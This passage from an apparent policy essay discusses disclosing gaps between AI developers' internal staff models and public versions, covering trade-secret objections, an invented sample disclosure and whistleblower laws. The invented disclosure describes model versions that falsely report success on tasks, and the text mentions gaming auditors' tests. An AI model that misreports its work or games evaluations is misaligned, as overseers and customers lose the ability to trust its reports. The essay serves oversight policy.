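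Another question is about how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, with a jump in hacking ability as an example. A developer could report no difference between two versions that are equally capable but not equally honest. The question about misalignment scores is more promising, because some of those tests measure whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. But it covers only the internal model's scores, and readers would also need the public version's scores on the same tests.

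Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four of the 15 questions, since answering all of them may be too much at first. Developers would disclose the behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, the divergence in capabilities, the protections in place, and the share of changes to the training pipeline that human experts review. This is a reasonable choice for managing danger without asking much of developers. However, the shorter list omits the questions about model family and misalignment scores, which would be more useful for detecting a more reliable staff version.

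#### Trade secrets and racing

Developers may object that describing an internal model's family could reveal a large new training run to competitors long before release, and that details of how the model is used could expose valuable methods. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can give sensitive information to auditors and regulators first, publish it after a short delay, and keep public descriptions general. They note that OpenAI already publicly describes its mini and nano models as smaller, faster variants of its main ones.

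The delay makes disclosure less useful to customers, who want to know about a gap while it affects them. But the objection is weaker for reliability than for capability, because a company can publish false-report rates without revealing its prompts or training methods.

Disclosure could also intensify competition. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough or normalised figures, and giving the rest to regulators or to outside parties under confidentiality agreements. They consider the overall risk of racing minimal compared with the benefit of better oversight. That judgement seems optimistic for computing figures, which rivals would study closely. Publishing results on honesty could also start a race, but a race to make products more truthful would be welcome.

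A company can avoid an embarrassing disclosure by not looking for the fault. Charnock and colleagues mention that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their internal practices too closely. A rule that required companies to report only the reliability gaps they knew about would reward those that never compared their internal and public models, so the rule would also have to require the comparison.

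Outsiders also have difficulty verifying reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against them if the truth comes out. That deterrent is weaker when discovery is unlikely, as it may be for a small difference in prompts. Charnock and colleagues also want stronger external oversight, which embedded evaluators could provide if their assignments included comparing the models developers use with those they give the public.

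### A model disclosure on reliability

A disclosure that covered reliability could be short. The following example is an illustration with an invented company and invented figures.

> **Example AI: staff and public versions of Model X, July to September**
>
> Between 1 July and 30 September, 70 percent of our employees' requests went to a staff version of Model X. It has the same weights, reasoning effort and filters as the public version in our app, but its system prompt also tells the model to report failed and skipped checks. An outside auditor chose 1,000 tasks and gave them to both versions with the same files and permissions. The public version falsely reported success on 92 tasks and the staff version on 61, a difference of 3.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 4.8). On 2,000 factual questions, the public version gave a wrong answer with at least 90 percent confidence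 80 times and the staff version 78 times, which is no clear difference. We began testing the new instruction on staff on 1 July, and by 31 October we will either offer it to all customers or publish our reason for not doing so. The auditor also checked a random sample of staff requests to confirm which version answered. We have not published the full prompts here, but the auditor has read them.

The company would have to publish this every three months for any staff version that handled more than, say, a tenth of employees' requests. Without a threshold, it would have to test every brief experiment. A company could stay below the threshold by splitting its staff version into a dozen slightly different ones, so the rule should combine the requests handled by versions with the same honesty instructions or post-training.

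The date for extending the change to customers distinguishes a trial from a lasting advantage. If the company missed it, customers would know and could ask why. The company might have a good reason, such as finding that the instruction made the model too hesitant, but it would have to explain that reason.

In this example, the confidence interval depends on how often the versions disagreed. The public version alone failed on 55 tasks, the staff version alone on 24, and both on 37. The standard error is √[(0.055 + 0.024 − 0.031²)/1,000], or about 0.9 percentage points. The full report should include these counts so readers can check the calculation.

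The disclosure would reveal when engineers had improved their own tool but neglected to improve the one customers use. It would not protect customers in the less common case where a company hid a second staff version from its auditor or trained both versions to do well on the auditor's tasks.

### What employees can report

Employees can supply facts that no company report contains, such as which version their colleagues use, what its tests showed and whether anyone proposed giving it to customers. But few employees see all of this, and someone who knows about a difference in prompts may not know why it exists.

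Kwon and Casper report that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. The law bars retaliation when such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

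SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover an engineer who writes prompts for a coding tool. They would probably not protect even a covered safety researcher who reported only that staff had a more honest version than the public, since that is neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach of the transparency rules. The researcher would have a stronger case if the company had made false statements about following its safety framework. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so working on safety would not by itself have protected the people who told Axios about unreleased models.

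California's general whistleblower law is more useful for the test case. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to suspect a violation of state or federal law and reports it to a government agency. An engineer who reasonably believed that the company was deceiving customers about which version they received could report it as a consumer-law violation. But if the company made no misleading claim, there may be no violation to report.

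New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of consumer law as well as the AI Act, and in limited circumstances protects people who go public. Company policies can add internal channels. OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy, for example, explains how employees can report problems, but such a policy can't give them the same protection as a law that a court can enforce.

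Reports to the authorities may also remain secret. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an annual summary with anonymised totals. An employee could therefore tell the state that their company uses a better-tuned model than it gives the public, and customers might never learn which company it was.
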